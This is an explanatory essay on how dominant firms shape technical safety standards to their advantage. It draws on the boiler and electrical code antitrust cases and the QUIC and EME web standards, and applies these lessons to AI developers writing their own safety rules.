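# When the leading developer writes the safety standard, and how regulators have responded

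## What a technical standard is, and what its author can gain

A technical standard is a published set of requirements that products, tests or procedures should meet. Standards specify the thread of a screw, the thickness of boiler plate, the format of a web page and the way a laboratory measures exhaust fumes. Engineers need them so that parts from different makers fit together, and governments use them to write safety rules without putting every detail in a statute. The people who know a technology well enough to write its standard usually work for the firms that sell it, and the leading firm often supplies the first draft. This has happened with boilers, electrical equipment and web software, and it is now happening with artificial intelligence. Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) now write or help to write the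 safety rules and tests for their own products.

The US government defines a technical standard in Circular A-119, a policy that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised in 2016. The definition covers rules for products and production methods, terminology, test methods and management practices, but not codes of ethics. Members of standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), draft and approve most formal standards. OMB expects these bodies to be open to interested parties, prevent any single interest from dominating, give members time to read drafts and object, hear appeals, and reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. US agencies must use standards made this way instead of writing their own, unless doing so would be illegal or impractical.

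A company can also write a standard alone. Adobe, for example, released the PDF document format in 1993 and handed it to ISO only in 2007 (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026, *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*).

Someone then has to check that a product meets the standard. This is called conformity assessment, and it ranges from the maker's own signed declaration to inspection, laboratory testing and certification by an outsider.

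### How a private text comes to bind others

A technical standard that becomes the market default can constrain firms as much as a law does. Nobody has to use PDF, for example, but a software firm that ignored it would sell a product that could not open its customers' files.

Legislators can also name a private standard in a law without reprinting it. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *ASTM v. UpCodes* (2026) describes ten standards written by ASTM, a non-profit standards body. The International Code Council, also a private body, referred to them in its 2018 building code, which Philadelphia and other jurisdictions then adopted as law. Other laws encourage the use of a standard without requiring it. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* explains that Texas gives an AI developer a legal defence if it follows the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, or a comparable one. In the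 European Union, a product built to a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the law.

Contracts are a third route. Insurers and large buyers can demand compliance as a condition of doing business, and some industry groups license their patents only to members who follow the group's standards.

The last route is through the courts. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and lawyers on both sides offer standards as evidence of what reasonable care was. How much this evidence counts is in dispute. Fryc argues that voluntary AI frameworks are already becoming the baseline for reasonable conduct, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) similarly argues that they carry legal force through existing tort law. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported decisions about technology and found that courts were more reserved. Compliance almost never settled a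 case, and non-compliance was rarely enough by itself. Their sample is fairly small, but it consists of actual rulings. Fryc also concedes exceptions, such as a manufacturer that met the industry standard but resisted a safer design because of its cost.

The author of a weak standard cannot count on it for protection in court. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, tugboats without working radios to receive the weather forecast lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, because a whole trade can lag behind reasonable care. The author may still gain from litigation, since courts treat a failure to meet safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to an article in Lawfare. Rivals that fall short of the standard face that risk, but the author does not, because its product complied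 from the start.

### What the author decides

The drafter has to decide what to measure. A performance standard states the result a product must achieve and leaves the method open, while a prescriptive standard fixes the design or the materials. OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible. A prescriptive rule modelled on the author's product makes that product compliant on the day of publication and obliges everyone else to copy it. Performance tests can also favour the author if it picks the conditions under which its own product does well. OMB tells agencies that mainly empirical test methods ordinarily need less scrutiny than other standards. This part of its policy looks weak, because the choice of test can decide which products pass.

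The author can also gain from where the threshold is set. It knows its own scores and often has a fair idea of its rivals', so it can argue for a pass mark just below its own result. If its product is poor, it can argue for a mark so low that nothing has to change.

Definitions often contain hidden exemptions. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, gives the example of California's 2018 privacy act. Early drafts defined "personal information" so broadly that they threatened the business of many smaller advertising-technology firms, but dominant platforms could still argue that their own practices fell outside the definition.

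The date a standard takes effect matters because its author has known the text for months before anyone else reads it. If the date is early, competitors will still be redesigning their products when it arrives. An author whose own product does not yet comply benefits from a later date, because it can keep selling the old model until then.

No standard covers every case, so someone must interpret it. If the author's employees sit on the committee that answers questions about the standard, they can rule on a competitor's product. A dispute over such a ruling, made under a boiler code, reached the US Supreme Court. Interpretation can also shift without a ruling. Dickinson writes that California's regulators relied on the regulated companies to explain the privacy act's effects, and that these explanations gradually became law.

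The author may also keep part of the standard secret or charge for it, most obviously through patents. OMB accepts a standard that includes patented technology as a "voluntary consensus" standard only if the standards body's policies provide for licences on non-discriminatory terms, either free or at a reasonable royalty. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed to require finger-detection technology on table saws, but it withdrew the proposal in August 2025. The next month Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote that the proposal had come from the technology's only patent holder, and that the patent holder was using the rule to eliminate competition. His source was an opinion column, and the rule also had a plain safety purpose, so the motive is unproven. Even so, every other saw maker would have needed a licence from the patent holder or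 a way around its patent.

Copyright in the text gives a standard's author a smaller advantage. ASTM pays for its work by selling and licensing its standards, including those that have become law. In April 2026 a US appeals court let a start-up continue posting such standards for free, in a preliminary ruling that the copying was probably fair use. Gesmer and Updegrove (2026) warn in *IBR and Fair Use* that such rulings threaten the income standards bodies depend on. Secrecy is harder to judge in testing. Examiners have a good reason to hide test questions, but a company that both writes and takes a test has an advantage over those that only take it.

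### Raising rivals' costs

Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a firm gains an advantage from a requirement that burdens its competitors more than itself. Suppose a standard requires documentation, testing and an outside audit that together cost $20 million a year, whatever the firm's size. That is 0.2% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $10 billion, but 20% for a firm with revenue of $100 million, a larger share than many firms earn in profit.

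The large firm pays the same $20 million but can still gain overall. Suppose ten of the smaller firms, with combined sales of $1 billion, leave the market. If the large firm picks up a fifth of those sales at a 10% profit margin, it earns an extra $20 million, which covers the whole cost. Its true cost is probably lower than $20 million if the standard describes procedures it already follows.

All of this depends on the cost being fixed. California's attorney general expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the cost of complying with the privacy act, according to a 2019 assessment that Dickinson quotes. Legislators can avoid much of this effect by scaling the duty. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, for instance, Mehta (2026) proposes safety requirements that grow with an AI developer's capability and footprint and leave small projects free of heavy compliance. But if a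 $100 million firm makes something that can kill people, making it safely may cost $20 million, and the firm's size is no reason to excuse it from that cost.

### The case for letting the leader write

The leading developer knows how its product fails because it has the failure reports. Dickinson distrusts industry influence but argues that the most relevant knowledge is tacit and hard to transfer to a government office. That knowledge covers how users behave, how engineers adjust a system in deployment, and which trade-offs a firm has accepted. Agencies are also short of people who could use it. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise".

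A leader also brings a working design. People had used PDF for fourteen years by the time ISO took it up, and ISO finished the standard in about a year. A committee without an existing design has to guess which requirements are feasible, whereas the leader has already built the technology and can say what it cost.

Industry also pays the engineers who write the standards. OMB lists savings to the government among the reasons for using private standards, and Gesmer and Updegrove credit the voluntary system with producing essential safety standards for more than a century at no cost to taxpayers. Public bodies are also often slower. Dickinson describes US rulemaking as requiring so much procedure that agencies increasingly avoid it. Dangerous products stay on sale and harm people while officials consult, and in a fast-moving field the rule may be out of date by the time it is issued. A regulator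 that excludes the leading developer to stay neutral can end up with a standard that measures the wrong thing.

The leading developer's interests can also align with the public's. A serious accident with any firm's product can turn customers and legislators against the whole industry, and the largest firm has the most to lose.

### Regulatory capture

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the classic version of the opposing worry in 1971. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry shapes rules to serve its own interest. Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A rule may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a few firms and cost each consumer a few dollars a year. The firms therefore have a strong motive to hire lobbyists and lawyers, while consumers have little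 reason even to read the draft.

Capture can involve corruption, but it doesn't have to. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) recounts that before the Deepwater Horizon oil platform exploded in 2010, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling had accepted gifts and in some cases illegal payments from the companies it regulated. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points to superior expertise, staff who move between industry and government, and the power to set the agenda as other routes to capture. Technical standards give companies ample opportunity to influence regulators in all three ways.

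The main criticism of Stigler's theory is that it explains too much. Nearly every workable rule benefits some firm, so an observer who infers capture from the benefit will find it everywhere, including in rules that serve the public well. The theory also does not easily account for rules that industries opposed but failed to stop, or for the US deregulation of airlines and trucking around 1980, which removed protection that many incumbents wanted to keep. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, amended the theory in 1976 by arguing that politicians weigh the support of producers against that of consumers, so an industry seldom gets everything it asks for. California's privacy act fits Peltzman's version better than Stigler's because, by Dickinson's own account, it expanded users' rights despite the lobbying.

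Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety rules have enormous potential for capture because the technology changes fast, the companies know far more than the regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. He warns that powerful organisations could use such rules to enrich themselves unjustly. R Street, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in the older story of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds and bootleggers welcomed the reduced competition. Both arguments are about incentives, so finding out whether a particular AI rule was captured still requires looking at its text and history.

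Other researchers worry about the opposite result. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and the experts' main concern was that industry influence would leave AI with weak regulation or none. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and 13 named advocacy. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 articles published around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and counted 249 instances that fit known patterns of capture. These figures reflect what experts fear and what journalists notice, so they don't measure how much any rule changed. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, add that companies' own evaluation and alignment techniques can serve as tools for influencing the law.

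An author can make a standard too strict for rivals or too lax for the public. It is too strict when complying costs rivals money but adds little safety, and too lax when the author can meet it without removing a serious danger. The same standard can be both if, for example, it demands expensive paperwork from everyone but sets a pass mark that every existing product clears. The distinction matters for the remedy, because relaxing a requirement helps excluded rivals but may expose the public to more danger. It also affects who complains, since a competitor knows when a rule has hurt it and can hire a lawyer, while members of the public may learn that a threshold was too low only after an accident.

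Competition authorities hear mostly from competitors. They have three main tools. They can punish a company after the fact, and the European Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, but by then its rivals may be gone. They can accept commitments, which are legally binding promises a firm makes to avoid a finding of infringement. Commitments can change a design before it does harm if the authority understands the technology well enough to know what to ask for. They can also issue guidance on how they will treat standard-setting, which takes few resources but does not bind a court. US authorities also intervene in private lawsuits. Competition Policy International (2019) describes a suit by NSS, a security-testing company, against AMTSO, a body that sets standards for such tests. A 2004 statute protects genuine standards bodies from automatic antitrust liability, and in June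 2019 the Justice Department urged the court not to dismiss the claim before finding out whether AMTSO had the openness and balance of interests that the statute requires. These authorities have more difficulty acting against a lax safety standard. Unless competitors have agreed to keep it low, it may not harm competition at all, and the problem belongs to legislators and safety regulators.

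## Boiler and electrical codes: safety standards used against rivals

Boilers need a low-water fuel cutoff, a device that stops the fuel when the water level falls too far. Without one, a boiler can run dry and explode. The American company McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades when Hydrolevel entered it in the mid-1960s. Their rivalry led to *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), in which the U.S. Supreme Court made standards bodies liable for what their committee members do in their name.

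The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with over 90,000 members, wrote the boiler code, which 46 US states had adopted. The code required the cutoff to act when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, the tube that shows the water level. M&M's device used a float that dropped with the water and tripped a switch, while Hydrolevel's used a fixed probe. Because boiling water surges, the surface could briefly dip below the probe when the boiler was still safe, so Hydrolevel added a short time delay to prevent needless shutdowns.

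In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from M&M for several years, switched to Hydrolevel. John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that drafted and interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurer. ITT, the conglomerate that controlled the insurer, bought M&M within the year.

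James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer. It went out under the name of another M&M vice president. ASME's staff secretary routinely passed such letters to the subcommittee chairman, who was Hardin, so he answered a question he had helped write. He treated his reply as "unofficial", which meant he didn't have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. The secretary signed it without checking its accuracy and sent it on ASME stationery.

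Hardin's reply warned that the water might fall to a dangerous point during the delay. This was a risk only if the installer mounted the probe too low for the fuel to stop in time. M&M nevertheless instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the ASME code.

Hydrolevel heard about the reply months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but in the same letter it "confirmed the intent" of the original reply and ended with a warning suggested by James, who was by then chairman of the subcommittee. Customers stayed wary. After the Wall Street Journal reported on the dispute in 1974, ASME investigated, missed James's role in the original inquiry and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. His role became public only when he testified before a Senate subcommittee in March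 1975. Hydrolevel sued within a few months, but before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

M&M almost certainly valued James's committee seat because it helped the company shape safety codes. In a November 1973 memo, an M&M executive recommended keeping James on because of his "efforts and skill in influencing the various code making bodies". The executive called this a planned strategy and cited M&M's market share of more than 70% as proof that it worked. The memo was written to save James's job, so it may exaggerate his achievements.

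ITT and the insurer settled for $725,000 and $75,000 respectively, so only ASME went to trial. According to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, in *Hydrolevel Corp. v. American Society of Mechanical Engineers*, the jury assessed the damage at $3.3 million. The trial judge subtracted the settlements and tripled the rest to $7.5 million, because US antitrust law normally awards a successful plaintiff three times its loss. The appeals court upheld ASME's liability but ordered a new trial on damages, and ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million.

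### Why the Court held ASME liable

ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. Six of the nine justices ruled against it, five of them on the broad ground of apparent authority. Under this doctrine, an organisation is liable for what its agents do when outsiders have good reason to think they speak for it. Hardin's letter hurt Hydrolevel because it carried ASME's reputation, and customers would have had less reason to trust the same opinion from M&M.

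The U.S. Supreme Court also reasoned that if ASME were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about its committees. The Court wanted ASME itself to face the threat of damages because only ASME could change the procedures for all of its committees. It did not excuse ASME for being a non-profit, since ASME earned fees, prestige and influence from its codes.

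Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the three dissenters, thought this was unfair and dangerous. The boiler code ran to some 18,000 pages, and ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries about it a year. One fraudulent answer had exposed the whole society to a crippling judgment, while the companies that benefited had paid $800,000 between them. Powell suggested that ASME might stop answering questions. His complaint about fairness is hard to dismiss, but his prediction looked doubtful even then. ASME had already begun to publish its written inquiries and interpretations, which makes a private ruling against a competitor much harder to conceal. In a few instances, its review of them turned up technical errors, which it corrected.

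The majority did not decide how it would treat a good-faith reading of the code with reasonable support in health or safety, because nobody in the case was defending one.

### The vote on plastic conduit

Safety was a more serious issue in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1988. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body of more than 31,500 members, publishes the National Electrical Code and revises it every three years. The code covers conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. Almost all conduit was steel until 1980, when Indian Head began to sell a plastic version. The company described it as more pliable, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. There was also a scientific basis for fearing that plastic conduit could give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

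Indian Head asked the association to approve plastic conduit in the 1981 code. A professional panel agreed, and the proposal went to the 1980 annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present could adopt it. Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and sales agents to fill the meeting with new members who would vote no. Together they recruited 230 people, 155 of them through Allied. Allied's recruits included a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that did not sell electrical products. The steel group spent over $100,000 on membership, registration and attendance. Its leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, and few had the documents they needed to follow the meeting. Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390.

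Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which answered that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not violated them. A jury later agreed that Allied had broken no rules and had acted partly because it believed plastic conduit was unsafe. The jury still found Allied liable because it had subverted the consensus process and could have expressed its opposition in less restrictive ways. The jury awarded $3.8 million for lost profits, or $11.4 million after tripling.

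The association approved plastic conduit for buildings under three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987, so it had reversed the exclusion before the Supreme Court ruled in 1988. The height limit suggests that concern about high-rise fires was more than a pretext.

### Why the lobbying immunity did not apply

Allied's main defence was the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court rulings of 1961 and 1965. It protects people who ask the government to restrict competition. In the 1961 case, railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Court held that antitrust law did not apply, even though the railroads wanted to destroy a competitor and had used deceptive methods.

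Allied said it had done much the same thing. Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia had adopted the electrical code word for word, and 19 more had adopted it with minor changes, so Allied argued that the most effective way to influence the law was to influence the code. The trial judge accepted this argument and overturned the jury's verdict. The appeals court reinstated the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court, seven to two.

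The majority accepted that Allied genuinely wanted to influence legislation, but did not think this was enough. Otherwise competitors could fix a price as long as they also proposed it to a regulator. No government had given the association official authority, and its voters included people with a financial interest in the outcome. Allied had also gone beyond persuasion by organising the votes that decided the matter. When manufacturers, distributors and buyers vote to exclude a product, they are in part agreeing not to trade in it.

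The majority admitted that the case was "close to the line" and kept its holding narrow. Companies may still jointly lobby legislators with full immunity, and they may present accurate scientific evidence to a standards body. Indian Head recovered damages only for the harm that exclusion from the code caused by itself, not for harm from the code's adoption into law. A company that obtains the same exclusion directly from a legislature is therefore much safer from liability than one that packs a standards committee.

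Justice Byron White argued in dissent that companies would now hesitate to raise honest safety objections, because an excluded competitor could sue them and leave a jury to decide whether its product was dangerous. Calkins (1988), in *Developments in Antitrust and the First Amendment*, likewise wrote that the ruling had "created new uncertainties". The risk is real because litigation is expensive even for a company that wins. But Allied lost because of how it had voted down the proposal, and its engineers could have argued against plastic conduit at the meeting.

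### Safety as a defence

Ten years earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) addressed a more direct safety argument. The society's code of ethics barred its 69,000 members from competing on price. A client had to choose an engineer by reputation before discussing fees, and the engineer had to withdraw if the client insisted on comparing bids. When the government sued in 1972, the society argued that low bids would lead to careless design and endanger the public.

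The trial court made no finding on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it didn't need to. Antitrust law treats some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. Judges assess others under the "rule of reason", examining the business and the agreement's history and purpose to decide whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition. A defendant can't argue under this rule that competition itself is harmful, and an industry that wants an exemption has to ask Congress. The Court observed that cars, drugs, food and countless other products can injure people, so an exception for dangerous goods would amount to repealing the statute.

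Congress had given the society's view some support by telling federal agencies to choose engineers by a similar method. The justices answered that a buyer may decide to put quality before price, but sellers may not impose that decision on every buyer. The society had also weakened its case by allowing competitive bids abroad, until 1968, wherever local law or practice required them.

Safety codes can still be legal under this ruling. A sound code can help competition by giving buyers reliable information and letting any manufacturer that meets it compete for their business. In Allied Tube the justices recognised such benefits when experts judge products on their merits and the procedure keeps members with a stake in the result from biasing it. Competitors have a weaker defence when they agree to compete less and argue that the gain in safety makes up for it. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's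 *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert applied this point to AI developers that agree to slow the release of new capabilities, and wrote that the 1978 ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition.

### The rules for standards bodies today

By 1988 most lower courts already applied the rule of reason to private standard-setting. Congress made this the law for standards bodies in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. A body can gain further protection by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC of its work, within 90 days of starting if the project is new (Venable 2004). If it then loses a suit, it owes actual damages rather than triple. On the first jury's figures, ASME would have owed $2.5 million instead of $7.5 million.

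The limit does not apply to a company that takes part in an unlawful standards activity and stands to benefit from it. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, that company remains liable as before. This answers much of Powell's objection, because the heaviest penalty now falls on firms in M&M's position. The statutory definitions, which the Wireless Innovation Forum reproduces, also exclude agreements that divide markets or set prices, so those agreements get no protection.

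The European Commission tells standards bodies in advance what conditions an agreement must meet so that it will normally not restrict competition under EU law. The law firm Bird & Bird, summarising the guidelines that preceded the 2023 revision, lists four, all of which must be met: anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply with the standard, and access to it is on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The access condition matters most when a standard includes patents.

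ASME's handling of the 1971 inquiry would have failed the transparency condition. The conduit vote is a harder case because the steel companies exploited a meeting open to anyone who paid to join. Open participation also needs some balance of interests, or the side with the most money can buy the most votes.

### Standards that are too weak

If M&M had instead persuaded the subcommittee to approve a cutoff so slow that boilers sometimes exploded, Hydrolevel would have had no antitrust claim as long as it could sell such a cutoff too. The European conditions would not have prevented that approval either, because an open and transparent committee can adopt a weak standard and offer it to everyone on fair terms.

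These rulings also largely don't cover standards that a company writes alone. All three cases were decided under a provision of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, that applies to agreements between separate parties. A plaintiff challenging a standard written by one company would usually have to prove monopolisation or attempted monopolisation, which is harder.

Companies can break competition law by agreeing not to exceed a weak standard. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines give the example of competitors who meet to discuss environmental legislation and reach an understanding not to sell products cleaner than the law requires. The Commission treats this as a restriction of competition by its nature, so it does not have to prove the effects. In July 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for similar conduct, after they colluded with Daimler to avoid competing on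 exhaust cleaning beyond the legal minimum. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. There would have been no cartel if each carmaker had decided independently to do no more than the minimum.

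## QUIC and Encrypted Media Extensions: two web standards designed by market leaders

A browser and a website can work together only if both follow the same technical standards. A company that runs a popular browser and popular websites can test a new standard between its own products before offering it to everyone else. Google did this with QUIC, a faster way of moving data across the internet. With Microsoft and Netflix, it also designed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), an interface through which browsers play copy-protected video. Standards bodies approved EME in 2017 and QUIC in 2021. Any competitor can build QUIC from the published text, but a browser that follows the EME text still can't play Netflix without proprietary software from another company, often a rival.

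### How W3C and the IETF approve a standard

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for web pages and browsers. It has also worked on a signal for opting out of tracking and reviewed Google's proposals for online advertising. Its members are organisations, each with one seat on its Advisory Committee. In 2017 it had more than 400 members, including technology companies, entertainment trade bodies, universities and campaign groups.

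Working groups write the drafts. When W3C approved EME, it kept these groups small, typically under 15 people, and filled them with employees of member organisations, invited experts and its own staff (W3C, 2017). Each group's chair picked the editors, who could work for the company that had proposed the design.

A draft went through several public versions, and the group had to respond to the issues reviewers raised. Any individual could file a Formal Objection, which W3C's Director, web inventor Tim Berners-Lee, had to consider but could overrule. W3C told its groups to prefer a proposal that met only weak objections over one that most people supported but a few strongly opposed. It also said dissenters couldn't stop the work just by refusing to accept a decision.

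Before approving a standard, the Director also looked at whether people other than its authors had built products from it, and whether those products worked together. This check exposes a standard that is too vague, or too closely tied to one company's software, for anyone else to use. Members had three weeks to appeal the approval. If at least 5% of the Advisory Committee supported the appeal, the whole committee voted.

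W3C has since removed the Director's power to overrule objections. A Council now decides objections that the staff cannot settle, and W3C publishes the Council's reasons. In August 2025, W3C also dropped one of the stages before approval (W3C, 2025).

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises how computers exchange data, has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and participants speak for themselves, although an employer usually pays for their time. The chair judges whether there is "rough consensus" instead of holding a formal vote, meaning that the group has dealt with every serious objection even if some people still disagree. The draft then goes to the whole IETF for comment, and a steering group approves it as a Proposed Standard. The IETF doesn't strictly require working implementations at this point, but it requires at least two independent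 ones before it later promotes the specification to full Internet Standard.

A company could not win at the IETF by filling a room with voters, as the steel companies did with the electrical code, but one that pays ten engineers to follow a working group every day will still have more influence than one that pays none.

### QUIC: a replacement for TCP

For decades, websites relied on a transport protocol called the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) to move data between computers, and on a separate protocol, TLS, to encrypt it. TCP splits the data into packets, resends any that are lost and slows down when the network is congested.

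Google had already improved the layer above TCP with SPDY, a protocol it announced in 2009 that let a browser fetch many parts of a page at once over a single connection. The IETF used SPDY as the basis for HTTP/2, which it published in 2015, and Google then dropped SPDY. But HTTP/2 still ran over TCP, which delivers everything in order, so one lost packet held up every image and script behind it.

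QUIC divides a connection into separate streams, so a lost packet delays only the streams whose data it carried. It also sets up connections faster. TCP and the version of TLS then in use usually needed three round trips between browser and server before the browser could send a request. With a 150-millisecond round trip, the user waited 450 milliseconds, and more than a fifth of connections to Google had longer round trips. QUIC needed one round trip on a first visit. On later visits it usually needed none, because the browser had stored the server's public key and could encrypt its request immediately.

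*The QUIC Transport Protocol* (Langley, Riddoch and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google tested QUIC on its own users. Google added QUIC to Chrome in June 2013, at first only for the developers working on it. In early 2014 it turned QUIC on for fewer than 0.025% of users, and by January 2017 almost all Chrome users had it. Google also ran the servers, so it could change both ends of the connection whenever it wanted. Even a simple change to TCP could take more than ten years, because it had to wait for new operating systems and for the owners of firewalls, which tend to block unfamiliar traffic. Controlling both ends also made mistakes easier to contain. When Google discovered in December 2015 that a bug could leave some requests unencrypted, it switched QUIC off on all its servers and fixed the browser.

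For the comparison it published in 2017, Google randomly assigned equal numbers of users to QUIC and to TCP. To avoid overstating QUIC's benefits, it counted everyone in the QUIC group, including people whose connections fell back to TCP. On average, search results arrived 8.0% faster on desktop computers and 3.6% faster on phones. Interruptions to YouTube videos fell by 18.0% on desktops and 15.3% on phones. QUIC mainly helped people with slow connections. The median desktop search was only 1.5% faster, while the delay that one search in a hundred exceeds fell by 16.7%.

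These results are convincing for Google's own products because they rest on more than a billion samples, but they don't show how QUIC would perform on another company's website. Google also compared QUIC with an older version of TLS. The next version, TLS 1.3, removes a round trip by itself, so part of QUIC's advantage would have disappeared anyway.

By 2017 QUIC carried an estimated 7% of internet traffic, although the IETF was years away from approving it. Molavi Kakhki, Jero and colleagues point out in *Taking a Long Look at QUIC* (2017) that engineers normally publish repeatable tests of a new transport protocol before they deploy it at scale. Those tests matter even to people who never use the protocol, because an aggressive protocol can crowd out other traffic on a shared line. Google, for example, had designed a QUIC video connection to claim about as much bandwidth as the two TCP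 connections it replaced. Outsiders could examine such choices because Google had released the code and a test server, but the server wasn't tuned for full performance, and only Google could test the protocol on its own users.

### What the IETF changed

The IETF working group started in October 2016, according to slides Google's engineers presented to the IETF (2017). An early draft, Iyengar and Thomson's *QUIC* (2017), had one editor from Google and one from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

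Google's QUIC was a single design that covered everything from lost packets to encryption. The IETF working group split it into separate standards, so that engineers could revise one part without changing the rest, and wrote another for carrying web pages over QUIC, which became HTTP/3. Its most important change was to replace Google's own method for agreeing on encryption keys with TLS 1.3, a general standard that many more cryptographers had examined. The group also encrypted the packet numbers, which had been readable in Google's version. It published the core standard in May 2021, four and a half years after it began.

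Google didn't oppose replacing QUIC's original encryption with TLS 1.3. Langley and colleagues had mentioned the move in 2017 and expected the core design to survive, which it largely did. Google got most of what it wanted, but the IETF process still improved the result. It also gave other companies time to write their own versions while they could still influence the standard, including one Microsoft released in 2019. Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari now all support QUIC, and the makers of the other three browsers don't need Google's permission to use it.

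Even so, for several years Google's websites had an advantage over sites that used TCP. Langley and colleagues wrote that faster search and video directly affected revenue, so the head start was probably worth a lot. QUIC also hides information that network operators had used to diagnose faults. The IETF made them a small concession, an optional bit in each packet that they can use to estimate delays.

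No government had to approve QUIC. A competitor would also have had few grounds to complain to a competition authority, because it could read the drafts, comment on them and implement the protocol itself.

### How Encrypted Media Extensions plays a film

Streaming services once used plugins such as Adobe Flash and Microsoft Silverlight to stop viewers from copying films. These plugins had security flaws that browser makers couldn't fix. In 2012 Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed a standard interface that would let browsers handle copy protection, or digital rights management (DRM), themselves. Google and Microsoft each had a browser and a DRM system, and Netflix had a film streaming service.

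With EME, a protected film plays as follows:

1. The viewer presses play, and a script on the page checks through EME which decryption modules the browser has.
2. The browser starts to load the film and finds that it is encrypted. The module produces a licence request, and the browser passes it to the page.
3. The page sends the request to the streaming service's licence server.
4. The server checks that the viewer has paid. It returns a licence containing the key, in a form that only the module can read.
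5. The page passes the licence back through EME to the module, which decrypts the film so that it can appear on the screen.

EME standardises the messages between the page and the browser but leaves the decryption module unspecified. It ensures support for only one decryption system, Clear Key (W3C, 2017). Clear Key exposes the key to the page, so a viewer can copy it. The big streaming services therefore use proprietary modules, mainly Google's Widevine, Microsoft's PlayReady and Apple's FairPlay.

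The developer of a new browser can implement all of EME and still be unable to show a film from Netflix. W3C pointed out that anyone may create another decryption module, but each streaming service would have to trust that module with its films and issue licences for it. Maddock, in *The End of Indie Web Browsers*, finds it hard to imagine an individual or small business achieving this. In practice the developer has to license a module from Google or Microsoft, which both make competing browsers. Apple doesn't appear to license its own.

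W3C's check for independent implementations didn't catch this problem. Several companies showed that their browsers handled EME in the same way, but those browsers already had decryption modules. W3C would have found the problem if it had required a newcomer without an existing licence to play a film from a commercial service.

The old plugins were proprietary too, but Adobe and Microsoft gave them directly to viewers, so a small browser could use them without its own licence. Small browsers would probably have lost this option anyway, because the large browsers were dropping plugins for security reasons.

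### The dispute over security research

The fiercest argument at W3C was about the laws that protect DRM. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing it, in many cases even for an otherwise legal purpose, and European countries have similar laws. The company that makes a decryption module can therefore sue someone who breaks into it to look for security flaws.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that belonged to W3C, filed a formal objection to the EME project. It later offered to drop its opposition if W3C made its members promise not to use these laws over EME unless they also had another legal claim. Under this covenant, a film studio could still have sued a pirate for copyright infringement, but not a researcher merely for bypassing the module. EFF (2017) also wanted to protect other uses, such as software that would have to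 bypass the protection to scan Netflix's films for flashing scenes and warn viewers with epilepsy.

Security researchers, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, signed EFF's call for the covenant. W3C's leaders refused to require the covenant and suggested a discussion group that had no binding powers and was not due to report until long after EME was finished. W3C received about 23 objections when it proposed to extend the working group's charter, according to Le Hégaret (2017), who led the project for W3C. The working group did its technical work in public, but W3C kept the Advisory Committee's discussions confidential, so outsiders couldn't follow the whole argument.

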